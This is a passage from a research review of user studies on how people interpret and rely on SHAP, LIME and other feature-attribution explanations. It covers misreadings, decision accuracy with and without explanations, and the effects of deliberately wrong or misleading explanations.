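
Most people who receive SHAP scores at work are not data scientists. They gradually form an idea of how the model behaves from explanations of individual cases. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied whether this produces an *illusion of explanatory depth*. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) coined the term for people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it.

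Participants played private lenders on a fictional lending platform. A model of 100 decision trees predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features, including credit history and number of dependants. The screen showed 16 loan requests in a table, with cells coloured by their real SHAP scores. Red marked values that raised the predicted risk from the average of 32%, blue marked values that lowered it, and hovering over a cell showed by how much. In one request, for instance, having three or more dependants lowered the risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could load another 16 requests, or make up a borrower and see the model's prediction.

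Forty people, recruited through a university mailing list, took part over video with a moderator. Another 107, all with at least an undergraduate degree, took part through a crowd-work site. The crowd workers first spent about five minutes looking at only the predictions. Everyone then explored the SHAP scores for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, took a test and saw the correct answers. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 meant they knew the relative importance of the features, and 7 meant they also knew the effects of particular values and how features interact.

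| Average rating after | With a moderator (40) | Crowd workers (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring SHAP scores | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the correct answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the crowd workers rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the scores. The crowd workers also ended up with a lower rating than before they had seen any scores. Writing an explanation led 48% of the moderated group to lower their rating, but only 25% of the crowd workers. Most crowd workers stayed confident until they saw their results. They had also spent less time exploring the scores, an average of 3.8 minutes compared with 9.8 for the moderated group.

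The test had eight questions. Six asked people which of five ranges the model's prediction for a new borrower would fall into. The other two asked them to pick the riskiest or safest of three borrowers. The moderated group got 2.85 right on average and the crowd workers 2.66, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing. People learned something about the model, but much less than a rating near 5 implies.

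Six of the moderated participants thought aloud as they worked out how the model behaved. They scanned the columns for rules that always held. One soon decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of other features, then loaded more borrowers and found a counterexample. Others remembered combinations of two features, such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk", and missed that a third feature, such as gender, also played a part. Some expected effects to run in one direction, so that each extra dependant would push the risk the same way, and called the model illogical when this didn't happen. All six realised that features interact, but they often misjudged how much.

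Chromik and colleagues did not test a group that saw only predictions, so it is hard to say how much of the illusion was due to SHAP. The crowd workers rated their understanding at 4.33 without any scores. Seeing the scores added about 0.4, some of which may reflect more time with the model. People who do badly on a test might also lower their rating of their own understanding. The results are good evidence that people overestimate what they have learned about a model from explanations of single cases, but weaker evidence that the explanations cause the overestimate.

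### When an average looks like a rule

SHAP software also ranks features by the average size of their scores across all cases, ignoring whether each score is positive or negative. This average can hide how much a feature's scores vary from case to case. Suppose one feature in a fraud model scores 1 for every payment, while another scores 10 for one payment in ten and 0 for the rest. Both average 1, so they rank equally, although the second feature contributes nothing for nine payments in ten.

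In *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, most of them Microsoft researchers, studied how model developers use these rankings. All ten developers they interviewed relied on the rankings somewhere in their work, and some knew about the problem with averages. Seven of the ten then took part in a second study. They first saw the standard ranking for a model and more detailed charts, and described what the model had learned. They then reconsidered their descriptions after seeing three more rankings, which were based on the range of each feature's scores, the range without the most extreme 5% at each end, and the share of cases in which the feature was among the top three.

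For a model of income, features ranked differently depending on how their scores were summarized. Capital gains were among the top three features for only 20% of people, although their third-place average score might suggest that they matter for most. Weekly working hours had a much lower average score but were in the top three for 34%. Capital losses ranked eighth by average but second by range, because a few people had extreme values.

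When they saw only the standard ranking, most developers described the model in terms of its top few features. After seeing alternative rankings, they became less sure. One said, "I'm not sure which one to trust". Five of the seven used the disagreements between rankings to look for new insights or bugs, and one developer found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which was almost certainly a data error. The detailed charts had contained much of the same information from the start, but the developers had still been overconfident.

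Okeson and colleagues did not score the developers' descriptions, so we know the developers became less certain but not whether they became more accurate. All seven saw the standard ranking first, and a second look alone might have made them more cautious. Several said they would rarely have time to compare four rankings at work.

### How people turn scores into answers

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) presents a computer model of how a person gets, step by step, from a set of scores to a conclusion, which none of the studies above explains. The study used forward simulation with three small datasets on wine quality, forest types and income, and each case had five features. One group saw no explanation, a second saw attribution scores with a direction towards one label or the other, and a third saw only "importance" scores, which the researchers made by setting all negative scores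 to zero. The scores came from SHAP for some datasets and from LIME for others.

To find out what strategies people use, the researchers asked 20 students to think aloud. They heard four:

- **Sensitive features:** The person picks a few features that seem to separate the labels in general and ignores the explanation.
- **Salient features:** The person looks at the features with the largest scores in this case and tries to remember earlier cases with similar values.
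- **Attribution sum:** The person adds up the evidence for each label. If the scores have no direction, they guess each feature's direction from memory.
- **Importance patterns:** The person treats the scores as if they were the feature values. One student decided that the answer was type 1 whenever vinegar taint was more important than alcohol. This is unsound, because a feature's score depends on its value, which the student was ignoring.

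CoAX turns each strategy into a formula. For strategies that rely on memory, it gives every remembered case a weight

$$S=e^{-\alpha d+A},\qquad A=-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln t$$

Here *d* is how much the remembered case differs from the new one on the features the person attends to, α sets how much those differences count, and *t* is the time since the person saw the case. A memory four times as old therefore has half the weight, and CoAX ignores memories that have faded below a threshold. The weights determine how likely each answer is. If the remembered cases with label 1 have a total weight of 3 and those with label 2 have a total weight of 1, the simulated person answers "label 1" with a probability of 75%. For the attribution sum, CoAX adds the scores and converts the total into a probability.

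Bin Rawshan and colleagues then fitted these formulas to the answers of 335 online participants, who each had 20 practice cases and 72 test questions. The answers of about 14% of participants looked most like random guessing. Of the rest, everyone who saw scores with a direction fitted the attribution sum. With importance scores, 37–39% of sessions fitted the attribution sum, 18–37% salient features and 3–7% importance patterns. In the remaining 22–35%, people seemed to ignore the explanation.

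Scores with a direction also led to more correct answers than no explanation. This result favours attribution scores, but it is limited because SHAP scores are built to add up, so a person can often work out the model's answer by summing the bars without understanding any of the features. Tests with the scores hidden are more informative. People who had practised with either kind of score still did better on these than people who had never seen any, so they had learned something that lasted. But only 32–65% of those who had practised with scores with a direction kept using the attribution sum, while the others relied instead on a few favourite features.

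CoAX reproduced people's overall pattern of right and wrong answers well. On the income data, its accuracy for each combination of strategy and display correlated at 0.95 with real people's accuracy. Some of this agreement is built in, because the researchers set up the simulated people using values fitted to the real ones. The correlation also compares average accuracy, so it does not show that CoAX and people get the same cases wrong.

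CoAX was less successful at fitting individual answers. When people saw scores with a direction, it typically assigned a probability of about 73% to the answers they chose, compared with 65% for the best of three standard machine-learning models. With importance scores, the figures were 68% and 55%. But CoAX has more adjustable settings. On the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra settings and where lower is better, CoAX is only slightly ahead of the best rival for importance scores (25.8 against 27.0) and is behind it for scores with a direction (25.7 against 21.3). CoAX is a plausible account of how people reason, but these results are not strong evidence that it predicts individual answers better than simpler methods.

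Error rates may also be higher among the general public. The researchers excluded another 165 people who failed a comprehension check, about a third of those who took it, and these people may be the most likely to misread a chart.

### Types of misreading

Apart from mistaking the score for the prediction itself, most of the errors in these studies fall into three types.

Some readers take a feature's score to mean that the feature causes the outcome in the real world. One respondent in Kaur and colleagues' survey praised the income model for predicting higher incomes for widowed people, "since they are more likely to inherit assets". The chart showed only that the model gave weight to being widowed, and the respondent supplied the reason. Kaur and colleagues quote several such stories but did not count them, so we don't know how common they are. People can also invent a reason for a pattern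 without believing that the feature causes the outcome, although inventing one makes that belief easier to hold.

Other readers expect from a score that raising or lowering the feature would move the prediction in a known direction. The proofs in the previous section show why this can be wrong. The best evidence on how often people make this inference comes from *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, by Xuan, Small and colleagues. They showed 200 people, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, a bar chart of how important each feature was to a model of disease risk. The chart did not show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk. When asked about something the chart did show, such as which feature was most important, 68% answered correctly. The researchers also asked whether increasing two of the features, such as body mass index and insulin, would raise the predicted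 risk. The correct answer was that this could not be determined from the chart, but more than 61% said "true" or "false".

Someone guessing among the three answers would be wrong 67% of the time, so this figure alone does not prove that people held a firm mistaken belief. But those who got it wrong were more confident than those who got it right, which suggests that many were not guessing. Some may have relied on what they knew about health instead of the chart. The scores were not SHAP scores, but SHAP's standard ranking of features by average size has the same form and also doesn't show whether each feature raises or lowers the prediction. A SHAP chart of a single prediction does show this, which may make it even more tempting to read as instructions for changing the outcome.

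The third error is to treat a pattern from one case, or an average over many cases, as a general rule. The lenders who remembered pairs of features made this error, and so did the developers who summed up a model by its top few features.

| Misreading | How common it was |
|---|---|
| The score is the prediction or the true label | Frequent among the 48–55% of survey answers that showed no understanding of the axis (Kaur and colleagues) |
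| The feature causes the outcome | Quotations only, no count (Kaur and colleagues) |
| Changing the feature would move the prediction in a known direction | More than 61% on one question about a chart without directions (Xuan and colleagues) |
| A pattern in some cases holds for all | Observed among 6 lenders who thought aloud and 7 developers, no rate (Chromik and colleagues; Okeson and colleagues) |

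### Misreadings and decisions

A person can misread a score and still make the right decision. A fraud analyst may wrongly believe that opening a new account makes people dishonest, but if new accounts are riskier, she will be right to look at them closely. A jobcentre counsellor may misread a score and then ignore it because it conflicts with what she already believes about a client. We cannot learn from these studies how often either happens, because Chromik and colleagues' lenders never chose whom to lend to, and CoAX's participants predicted an AI's output for a wine, not whether the wine was good.

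Kaur and colleagues asked people whether the model was ready for use, which was the study's closest measure of a decision. About two thirds rated it above the midpoint of the scale, despite the planted errors. The rearranged charts made people doubt the model without detectably changing this rating, so changing people's beliefs about a model need not change what they would do with it. Everyone in the survey saw some kind of chart, so people might have been just as willing to use the model without any explanation.

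## Laboratory experiments comparing decisions with and without Shapley scores

Several laboratory experiments have measured whether people decide better with attribution scores than with a prediction alone. The scores were the attribution method's ordinary output, not altered to mislead. Some studies used SHAP and others used LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour near a given case and reports the linear model's weights. The two methods can give different numbers, but users see much the same kind of bar chart with either.

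### Checking a model's alerts

Banks and hospitals use models to raise alerts, which a person then confirms or dismisses. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested whether SHAP helps people make that decision. In their income experiment, 102 undergraduates on a machine-learning course judged whether a model was right to predict that certain people earned more than $50,000. Every screen showed five features, the model's confidence in that prediction and its average confidence. Each student judged ten cases without SHAP scores and then the same ten cases with them.

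The students were right 59% of the time without the scores and 61% with them. Chance alone would often produce a gap this large (p = 0.35), but that doesn't prove that SHAP had no effect. Weerts and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test, which ruled out a difference larger than five percentage points in either direction. The test statistics imply a gain of about 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −1 to +3.5. They also found no meaningful difference in mental effort on a separate set of cases.

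The real interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats the 978 pairs of answers as independent although they came from about a hundred students. The students also answered once before they saw the scores, which may have made them reluctant to change their answers.

A second experiment, on pupils' maths results, avoided that problem by showing each person the SHAP scores for one set of cases and not for another. It also tested whether the effect of SHAP depends on how reasonable the scores look. A strange explanation might warn people of a mistake, for example. To measure reasonableness, the researchers asked 20 students whether each feature value made the outcome more likely, less likely or neither, and compared their answers with the SHAP scores. For most cases the model was right and its SHAP scores agreed well with the students' answers.

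In the main part of the maths experiment, 57 people, mostly graduate students who knew the basics of SHAP, judged the alerts. Seeing the scores multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.1, but the 95% interval ran from 0.5 to 2.6. For someone who would be right 60% of the time without SHAP, that interval corresponds to being right between 42% and 80% of the time with it. The experiment therefore can't rule out either a large benefit or a large harm. It also didn't establish whether the effect depended on how reasonable the scores looked.

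The scores did influence what people thought about. In one case where a pupil's absences had a large SHAP score, 11 of the 29 people who saw the scores mentioned absences in their reasons, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not. Weerts and colleagues found similar shifts in five of the fourteen cases, but no case where the scores led people to drop a feature that others had used.

In the income experiment, students mentioned the model's confidence in their written reflections more often than anything except the features. When a SHAP score seemed counter-intuitive, they typically adjusted the confidence figure up or down in their heads. Weerts and colleagues found this reliance worrying, because a model that reports 80% confidence may be right much less than 80% of the time. The students wrote the reflections in groups after the task, so the reflections may not accurately describe what each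 person did.

### Confidence figures and explanations

If people rely on the confidence figure anyway, it might help them more than an explanation does. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) compared the two in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, using a model whose confidence figures closely matched its accuracy. Crowd workers each predicted the incomes of 40 people, saw the model's prediction, and then chose between their own answer and the model's. They gained five cents for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one. The researchers deliberately included many cases where the model was unsure, so it was right only 75% of the time, compared with about 65% for the workers on their own.

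In an experiment with 72 people, those who saw the model's confidence figures switched to its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. Those without the figures switched about equally often at every confidence level. Seeing the figures did not lead to more right answers, though. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so those who rejected a low-confidence prediction usually had no better answer of their own.

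Zhang and colleagues then showed SHAP bar charts to nine more people and compared this group with nine people who had seen confidence figures and nine who had seen only predictions. The charts had no detectable effect on when people trusted the model. Accuracy was slightly lower with SHAP, but the differences were well within what chance could produce (p = 0.46). With nine people per group, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect, so it is weak evidence about the effects of SHAP.

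Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues ran a larger test with 300 crowd workers in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021). Half predicted incomes and half predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Within each half, 50 people had no AI, 50 saw its predictions, and 50 saw its predictions with explanations. The explanations were rules from a method called anchor LIME, not scores. These rules are closer to the abductive explanations of the logic-based literature than to SHAP.

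On the income task, both AI groups did better than people without AI, but adding explanations to the predictions made no reliable difference (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, neither AI group reliably did better than people without AI. Explanations also didn't detectably change how often people followed the model or how confident they felt, so there was no sign that explanations caused overconfidence.

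Alufaisan and colleagues argue that a lack of statistical power does not explain the result, but this is true only for larger effects. Individual accuracy in one of the groups had a standard deviation of about nine points. With 50 people per group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of five points or more, but a poor chance of detecting one of two or three.

On the reoffending task, 10 of the 50 people who saw only predictions were more accurate than the model, compared with 3 of the 50 who also saw explanations. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence against explanations, but *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found something similar with explanations written by a language model. In that experiment, people relied on the AI more when they saw explanations but did not become more accurate on average. Fewer people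 outperformed the AI when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw only the prediction.

### A placebo explanation

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) used placebo explanations, bar charts with random values, to test whether merely showing a chart changes decisions. Each of 796 crowd workers compared ten pairs of models that predict Airbnb prices. For each pair, the worker saw both models' predictions for one listing, the size of each error, and a chart of the features that supposedly mattered to each model, then chose the model that would be more accurate on new listings. The researchers trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, and tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was always the right answer.

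Different groups saw SHAP scores, random bars, or the weights of ridge or lasso regression, simple linear models that people often regard as easy to interpret. Some groups saw models with 19 numerical features, while others saw models with eight more, mostly categories such as room type.

| Explanation | Right with 19 features | Right with extra features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
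| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

With the extra features, people who saw random bars were right 60.2% of the time, although the bars contained no useful information. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these people chose the model with the smaller error on the screen, which the instructions had warned against. That strategy would be right six times out of ten in this version of the task. The 69.5% accuracy with SHAP should therefore be compared with 60.2%, not with the 50% expected from guessing, which roughly halves SHAP's apparent benefit.

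The paper warns that attributions can lead to worse decisions, but the clearest case in the table is ridge regression with the extra features, which did 13.5 points worse than the placebo. SHAP did best overall, though this result is uncertain because the gap between the two models being judged differed across conditions. With the extra features, the two models had test scores of 0.65 and 0.29 in the SHAP condition, and 0.61 and 0.46 in the ridge condition. The wider gap may have made the better model easier to spot in the SHAP condition.

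### How closely people read the scores

Explanations can't help people who don't read them, a problem that Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*. They asked online participants to predict whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, which was correct for 11 of the 15 students, and then made a final choice. The analysis covers 283 people, of whom 72 saw no explanation, 74 saw highlighted features, 74 read a text and 63 saw a bar chart.

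Only the texts and bar charts used SHAP, and they came from a second round of the study. In the first round, the researchers chose the AI's suggestions themselves and then made highlights to match. The group without explanations also came from the first round, so differences between that group and SHAP users may partly reflect the change of AI.

In the second round, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling people to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. But the instruction was in the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read on. Across all cases, people took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

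When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 43% of the time. Compared with no explanation, a bar chart multiplied the odds of switching by about 4.9 (interval 1.2 to 21) and a text explanation by about 6.5 (2.0 to 22), though both intervals are very wide. Highlighting had no reliable effect. Explanations may therefore persuade people even though people mostly skim them.

Being persuaded is useful only if the advice is good. Overall, people switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. The gap was much smaller for some groups:

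| Group | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, AI experience | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Spillner and colleagues did not test these subgroup differences statistically, and they abandoned their original hypotheses after seeing how little participants read. The figures are therefore only weak evidence that SHAP explanations increase overreliance. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% on their first choice to 72.3% on their final one, about the same as the AI's accuracy alone.

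### What people carry over when the AI is gone

People may also learn from attribution scores and later apply what they learned. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) tested this in *Expl(AI)ned* with an investment game played for real money. The 607 participants decided whether to invest in each of a series of borrowers, knowing ten of the borrower's traits, such as patience and competitiveness. Investors got back double their stake if the borrower repaid and lost it otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had already decided whether to repay.

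Everyone first made decisions about ten borrowers alone. They then made 20 decisions with an AI's prediction, and about half the participants also saw a LIME chart of how each trait contributed to that prediction. Finally, they judged the original ten borrowers again without the AI. The researchers never told them during the game whether their decisions had paid off.

| Share of decisions that were right | Prediction only | Prediction and LIME |
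|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 60.3% | 60.7% |
| With the AI | 63.1% | 57.5% |
| After the AI | 62.7% | 56.5% |

The LIME group did 5.6 points worse while it had the AI's help and 6.2 points worse afterwards, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance. According to the working-paper version by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), the AI was right about 69.8% of the borrowers, so both groups would have done better by always following it.

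Most of the harm occurred in decisions about highly competitive borrowers. LIME showed that competitiveness counted strongly against repayment, which people already tended to believe. When the AI predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, people who saw LIME overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those who saw only the prediction. Their accuracy on these cases was 53.5%, compared with 78.9% for the other group. Bauer and colleagues conclude that the charts led people to give competitiveness too much weight. In effect, people counted it twice, because the AI's prediction already took it into account.

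Here the explanation misled people even though it was right about the model. LIME correctly showed that competitiveness lowered the prediction, but people treated this as a reason to reject the prediction.

The effect also persisted after the AI was removed, but only where it fit people's existing beliefs. In the last stage, the LIME group still gave competitiveness more weight than before. They had relied heavily on agreeableness at the start, and the LIME charts showed that it had little effect on the AI's output. They gave it less weight while the charts were on the screen, but went back to relying on it heavily once the charts were gone.

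In a second study, Bauer and colleagues asked 153 people from the German real-estate industry how much a flat's city, balcony and local share of Green voters added to its price per square metre. The participants then priced eight flats with no help, with AI predictions, or with predictions and SHAP scores, and stated their beliefs again. The average belief changed by about €165 in each of the groups without SHAP and by €299 in the SHAP group. People moved their beliefs towards the SHAP scores, and did so more when a score had the same sign as their original belief. For beliefs they held confidently, the effect of a SHAP score was about three times as strong when the signs matched.

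Participants also misapplied what they had learned to another city. The SHAP explanations had linked a high share of Green voters to higher prices in Frankfurt and Cologne. Bauer and colleagues then asked participants to estimate the price of a flat in Chemnitz, a mid-sized eastern city with a very different housing market. For a district with few Green voters, the SHAP group's average estimate was €3,140 per square metre, compared with €5,141 for people who had seen only predictions. For a district with many Green voters, the SHAP group's estimate was higher (€6,092 against €4,600), although this difference was statistically weaker.

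These results show that SHAP can change what experienced people believe about a market, but the researchers found no significant difference in how close the price estimates were to real prices. Explanations harmed accuracy only in the investment game, which used LIME and lay participants. SHAP charts could plausibly cause the same double counting, because SHAP scores also describe contributions that the prediction already includes, but Bauer and colleagues did not test this.

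### When explanations help

Some experiments have found that explanations improve decisions. Zhang and colleagues discuss one by Lai and Tan (2019), in which people tried to spot deceptive texts. On their own, people were right only 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87%. Explanations raised people's accuracy by making them follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

An explanation can raise accuracy without helping people tell good advice from bad, as long as the model is more accurate than its user. Suppose a person and a model disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the model is right on 80 of them. If an explanation makes the person switch to the model's answer in an additional 20% of these cases, regardless of who is right, she corrects 16 wrong answers and abandons 4 right ones. If the model is right on only 50 of the cases, she corrects 10 and abandons 10, so her accuracy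 doesn't change.

Explanations can also fail because they add little information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments, estimating how much useful information the explanations added to what people already knew. In one, on deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation improved decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations contained almost nothing about the right answer that people could not see for themselves. A null result in that task is unsurprising and doesn't mean that explanations would be useless in a harder one. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support.

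*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports the most promising result for a modified version of SHAP, from a preregistered experiment with about 420 people. Participants used one of two AIs and saw no explanation, ordinary SHAP scores, or ordinary SHAP scores alongside the modified version, ILIV-SHAP. With one of the AIs, people who saw both kinds of score did better than those who saw only ordinary SHAP (p = 0.002) and those who saw no explanation (p = 0.010). Ordinary SHAP alone tended to keep people's answers closer to the AI's. These results support redesigning the scores more than they support using the standard ones.

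*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports slightly higher accuracy with feature-based explanations (p = 0.035), but the researchers did not consider this enough to reject the hypothesis of no difference. The AI's confidence had a much clearer effect, with high confidence multiplying the odds that people would rely on the AI by about 3.4.

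### How far to trust the null results

Many of these experiments did not find an effect of explanations, but most had small samples and could have missed one. Among the comparisons of ordinary SHAP with predictions alone, only the income experiment by Weerts and colleagues rules out more than a small average effect, and only for students judging five features.

The tasks were hard enough to leave plenty of room for improvement, since people without explanations were right roughly 60 to 65% of the time in most of these studies. A more serious problem is that participants rarely knew anything the model didn't. A fraud analyst may know that her customer has moved abroad, but a crowd worker sees the same few census details as the model. In the experiment on confidence figures, Zhang and colleagues tried to create such an advantage by giving some participants a person's marital status, which they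 were told the model lacked. This did not change how often people followed the model, but the researchers did not repeat the test with SHAP.

Experiments with few features may also miss a benefit of SHAP. Weerts and colleagues expected SHAP to save time and effort mainly when there are too many features to keep in mind, so experiments with five or even thirteen features are a weak test of that.

LIME made decisions worse in the investment game even though participants earned money for good ones, so any carelessness caused by low stakes can't be the whole explanation. However, the payments were small, averaging $1.52 on top of a $4 fee, and nobody risked a job or a patient's health.

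The average effect can also be near zero if Shapley scores increase overreliance but reduce underreliance by a similar amount. Weerts and colleagues measured overall accuracy, so they could have missed such a shift. The shift matters when a missed fraud costs far more than an unnecessary check.

Another limit is that participants typically spent about 20 to 30 minutes on these tasks. With months of practice and feedback, people might learn when the scores are useful, or they might stop looking at them.

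## Experiments that show people wrong or altered scores

In most of the laboratory experiments, people saw the scores the attribution method produced, and the researchers couldn't say how wrong those scores were. Other researchers choose the errors themselves, so they know what is wrong with each explanation and can test more directly whether a wrong explanation leads to worse judgement.

### Four levels of correctness

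Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, created the data and the AI themselves, so they knew the correct explanation for every decision. Each case was a jagged line 200 points long. They added either a peak or a valley, 30 points wide, somewhere along the line. The AI answered "Class A" for a peak and "Class B" for a valley. The rest of the line varied at random, with peaks and valleys of a similar size, so the added one was hard to find by eye.

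A heatmap over the line showed which stretch had supposedly determined the decision. One group saw the heatmap in the right place. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted it sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the true stretch. The heatmap looked the same for a peak as for a valley, so people had to examine the line underneath to find the answer.

The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, made 20 practice predictions of the AI's answer and saw the real answer after each one. They then made 20 more predictions without feedback. This task is called forward simulation, and guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

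| Heatmap overlap with the true stretch | People | Average test accuracy | People who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People did 14.6 points worse at 70% than at 100% (95% interval 7.0 to 22.2), and 8.1 points worse at 70% than at 85%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Performance at 55% was almost the same as at 70%, and the researchers could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more. They suggest that extra errors do little additional harm below some threshold between 70% and 100%.

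A simpler explanation for the flat part of the curve is that people in the 70% group were already only 4.4 points above guessing, so they could hardly have dropped another 10. Once people were that close to guessing, the curve would flatten even if every extra error made the heatmap less useful.

The averages also combine very different individual results. With a fully correct heatmap, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of 20 test cases right, while many others scored close to chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. So the errors mainly reduced the number of people who worked out what the AI was doing. Even among the 23 who did well, only 12 could name the pattern. Nine described a wrong one, and two said they had found none or described only the heatmap.

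People's own ratings did not reliably reflect how well they could predict the AI. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, 40% and 37% agreed, even though they could barely predict it. With fully correct heatmaps, people who gave higher ratings also tended to predict better, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.43. With wrong heatmaps, most of these correlations were close to zero. It therefore seems least informative to ask users whether an explanation helped them when the explanation is bad.

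Everyone in the experiment saw a heatmap, so Baer and colleagues can't tell whether the wrong heatmaps misled people or merely failed to help. Accuracy of 52.5% is about what people with no useful information would achieve.

### What this means for computed measures of quality

Developers seldom test attribution methods on people. They usually compute a measure of correctness, also known as faithfulness, and treat a higher number as a sign of a better explanation. Some measures show how much the attribution overlaps with the features known to matter, as in the heatmap experiment. More commonly, developers change the features with the highest scores and measure how much worse the prediction gets.

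The heatmap experiment gives developers reason to be careful with both. A large loss of correctness affected people, which supports measuring correctness. But the experiment could not establish whether a loss of 15 percentage points matters, and developers may be choosing between methods based on smaller differences. Even when the heatmaps had a perfect score, more than half of the participants could not predict the AI reliably.

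It is also unclear which measure to use. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on artificial data with two classes and a known stretch that distinguished them. They graded three attribution methods, none of them SHAP, with both kinds of measure. The two correlated weakly and often disagreed about which class had the better attributions, so a threshold found with overlap can't be converted into a threshold for the other measure.

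The result for SHAP also depends on the standard of correctness, because some exact scores in the proofs were right by Shapley's formula but wrong by the logic-based standard.

Earlier researchers looked for a link between computed correctness and human performance by comparing existing explanation methods. One experiment, which Baer and colleagues attribute to Colin and colleagues, also used forward simulation, with images. It found no clear link, and on some datasets people did worse with the more correct explanations. But the methods also differed in how cluttered their heatmaps looked, which could have hidden a benefit of correctness.

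### Misleading explanations for a task people can't check

In the heatmap experiment, the explanation was people's only clue to the AI's answer. At work, people usually see the answer as well. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) tested misleading explanations shown alongside the AI's answers, in tasks where people could not easily check those answers.

The 162 participants judged whether people had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day, or whether water was safe to drink. Each person judged four cases on each of two topics. A system called SAL3 offered an answer to every case, but it answered at random, and the researchers picked cases so that it was right exactly half the time.

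One group saw only SAL3's answers, while the other also saw explanations that related each answer to similar past cases. For example, one explanation was that about 86% of people with similar values were at low risk of a stroke. The figures came from real data but were unrelated to how SAL3 had reached its answers, and people did not learn how many past cases the figures were based on.

Participants first gave their own answer. When SAL3 gave a different answer, an explanation roughly doubled the odds that they would switch to that answer (odds ratio 2.18, 95% interval 1.04 to 4.56). Someone who would otherwise switch 30% of the time would switch about 48% of the time with an explanation. Explanations also roughly doubled the odds of a higher confidence rating for the final answer (odds ratio 2.06, interval 1.04 to 4.07).

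The effect on stated trust was somewhat clearer, even though the system was no more accurate than chance. Explanations multiplied the odds of a higher rating for "I trust the system" by 2.7 (1.36 to 5.31). They multiplied the odds of a higher rating for letting the system finish the labelling alone by 2.0 (1.05 to 3.72).

People who were less confident in their first answer were more likely to switch to SAL3's. Those who were not confident switched about 71% of the time without an explanation and 87% with one, while those who were fully confident switched only about 10% and 14% of the time. The gap was largest among people who were fairly confident, who switched under 25% of the time without an explanation and over 50% with one. However, the statistical test found no reliable evidence that the effect of explanations depended on initial confidence. Agreement with SAL3 had a much bigger effect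 on confidence than explanations did. When SAL3's answer matched a person's own, the odds of a higher final confidence rating were almost ten times as high.

Sadeghi and colleagues counted every move towards SAL3's answer, right or wrong, and some of the extra moves may have been reasonable. The software gave the share of similar cases only when at least 60% of them supported SAL3's answer. Otherwise it listed features that would have to change for the answer to be different. In the stroke cases, SAL3's two right answers came with the share of similar cases, and its two wrong answers came with the list of features. Over all twelve cases, the share accompanied four right answers and two wrong ones. An attentive participant could therefore have learned something about the right answer from the explanations, even though the explanations misdescribed the system.

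The experiment is decent evidence that a plausible explanation of an unreliable system makes people trust the system more, but weaker evidence that the explanation made their decisions worse.

### Right advice with a bad explanation

A bad explanation may also make people less likely to follow good advice. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) gave 22 master's students in artificial intelligence 19 logic puzzles, with answers from a simulated chatbot. The chatbot answered 13 correctly, seven with correct reasoning and six with bad reasoning. In one of those six, the odd word out was "flowers", because all the other words were names of flowers. The chatbot picked the right word but explained that the others were colours.

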